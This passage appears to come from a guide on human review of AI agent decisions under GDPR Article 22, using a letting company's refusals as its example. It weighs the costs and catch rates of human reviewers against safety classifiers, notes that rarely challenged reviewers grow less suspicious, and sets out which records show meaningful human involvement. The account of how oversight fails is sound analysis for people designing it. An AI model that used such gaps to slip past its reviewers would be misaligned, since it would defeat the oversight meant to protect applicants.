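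Suppose each harmful action costs €2,000, each wrongful stop costs €5 (ten minutes to sort out), and each prompt costs €0.50 (one minute of a person's time). The human reviewers prevent about €5,400 of harm, but answering the prompts costs €5,000 and the wrongful stops cost about €1,500, so the company loses about €1,100. The classifier prevents €35,600 of harm, and its wrongful stops cost €200. For the classifier that makes more wrongful stops, those stops cost about €4,200, which is still less than the harm it prevents. But if each one delayed an urgent payment and cost €50, they would cost about €42,000, more than the harm prevented.

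Better prompts would help the human reviewers. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for their design, reviewers would stop 15 of the 20 harmful actions, but they would also stop about 1,400 harmless ones and, at 33 seconds per decision, spend 92 hours on the 10,000 decisions. In practice, reviewers who rarely saw a harmful request would probably become less suspicious and stop fewer harmful and harmless actions alike.

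### Which records show that a person decided

A rejected applicant will ask what happened in their own case, but a catch rate only describes reviewers in general. The most useful records for showing that the reviewer was meaningfully involved therefore show which documents they opened in that case, how long they spent on it, and what reasons they gave. A provisional decision that the reviewer recorded before seeing the agent's recommendation would be especially good evidence.

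The ICO recommends logging when and why reviewers override an AI system, and what they considered before making their final decision. Its guidance is for UK law, but these records would also help a controller under the GDPR. For the letting company, the reasons for accepting the agent's recommendation matter just as much as the reasons for overriding it, because most applicants who complain will be those whose refusals the employee confirmed.

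Job descriptions, training records and caseloads can show that reviewers were able to do the work. Results from planted cases can show that they usually notice errors. This is supporting evidence, and a 90% catch rate wouldn't make up for a refusal that an employee approved in four seconds without opening the file. Poor results would also damage the company's case, because full logs are less convincing if reviewers miss nearly every planted error.

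Records also have to cover both acceptances and rejections. The ICO describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The manager is meaningfully involved in the first decision but may not be in the second. An employer that kept detailed notes only on the people it hired would have no evidence about the rejected candidates, who are the most likely to complain.

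An automated screen can make decisions safer without adding a human decision. Suppose the letting company uses a second model to compare each refusal with the applicant's documents, and wrong refusals fall from 15 a month to 3. That spares 12 applicants a month a wrong refusal, probably more than an employee clicking "approve" would. But no person has considered the refusals that the screen lets through, so they are still solely automated, and the company needs an exception and safeguards for them. If the screen sent the most doubtful refusals to an employee with time to read them, only those cases could fall outside Article 22.
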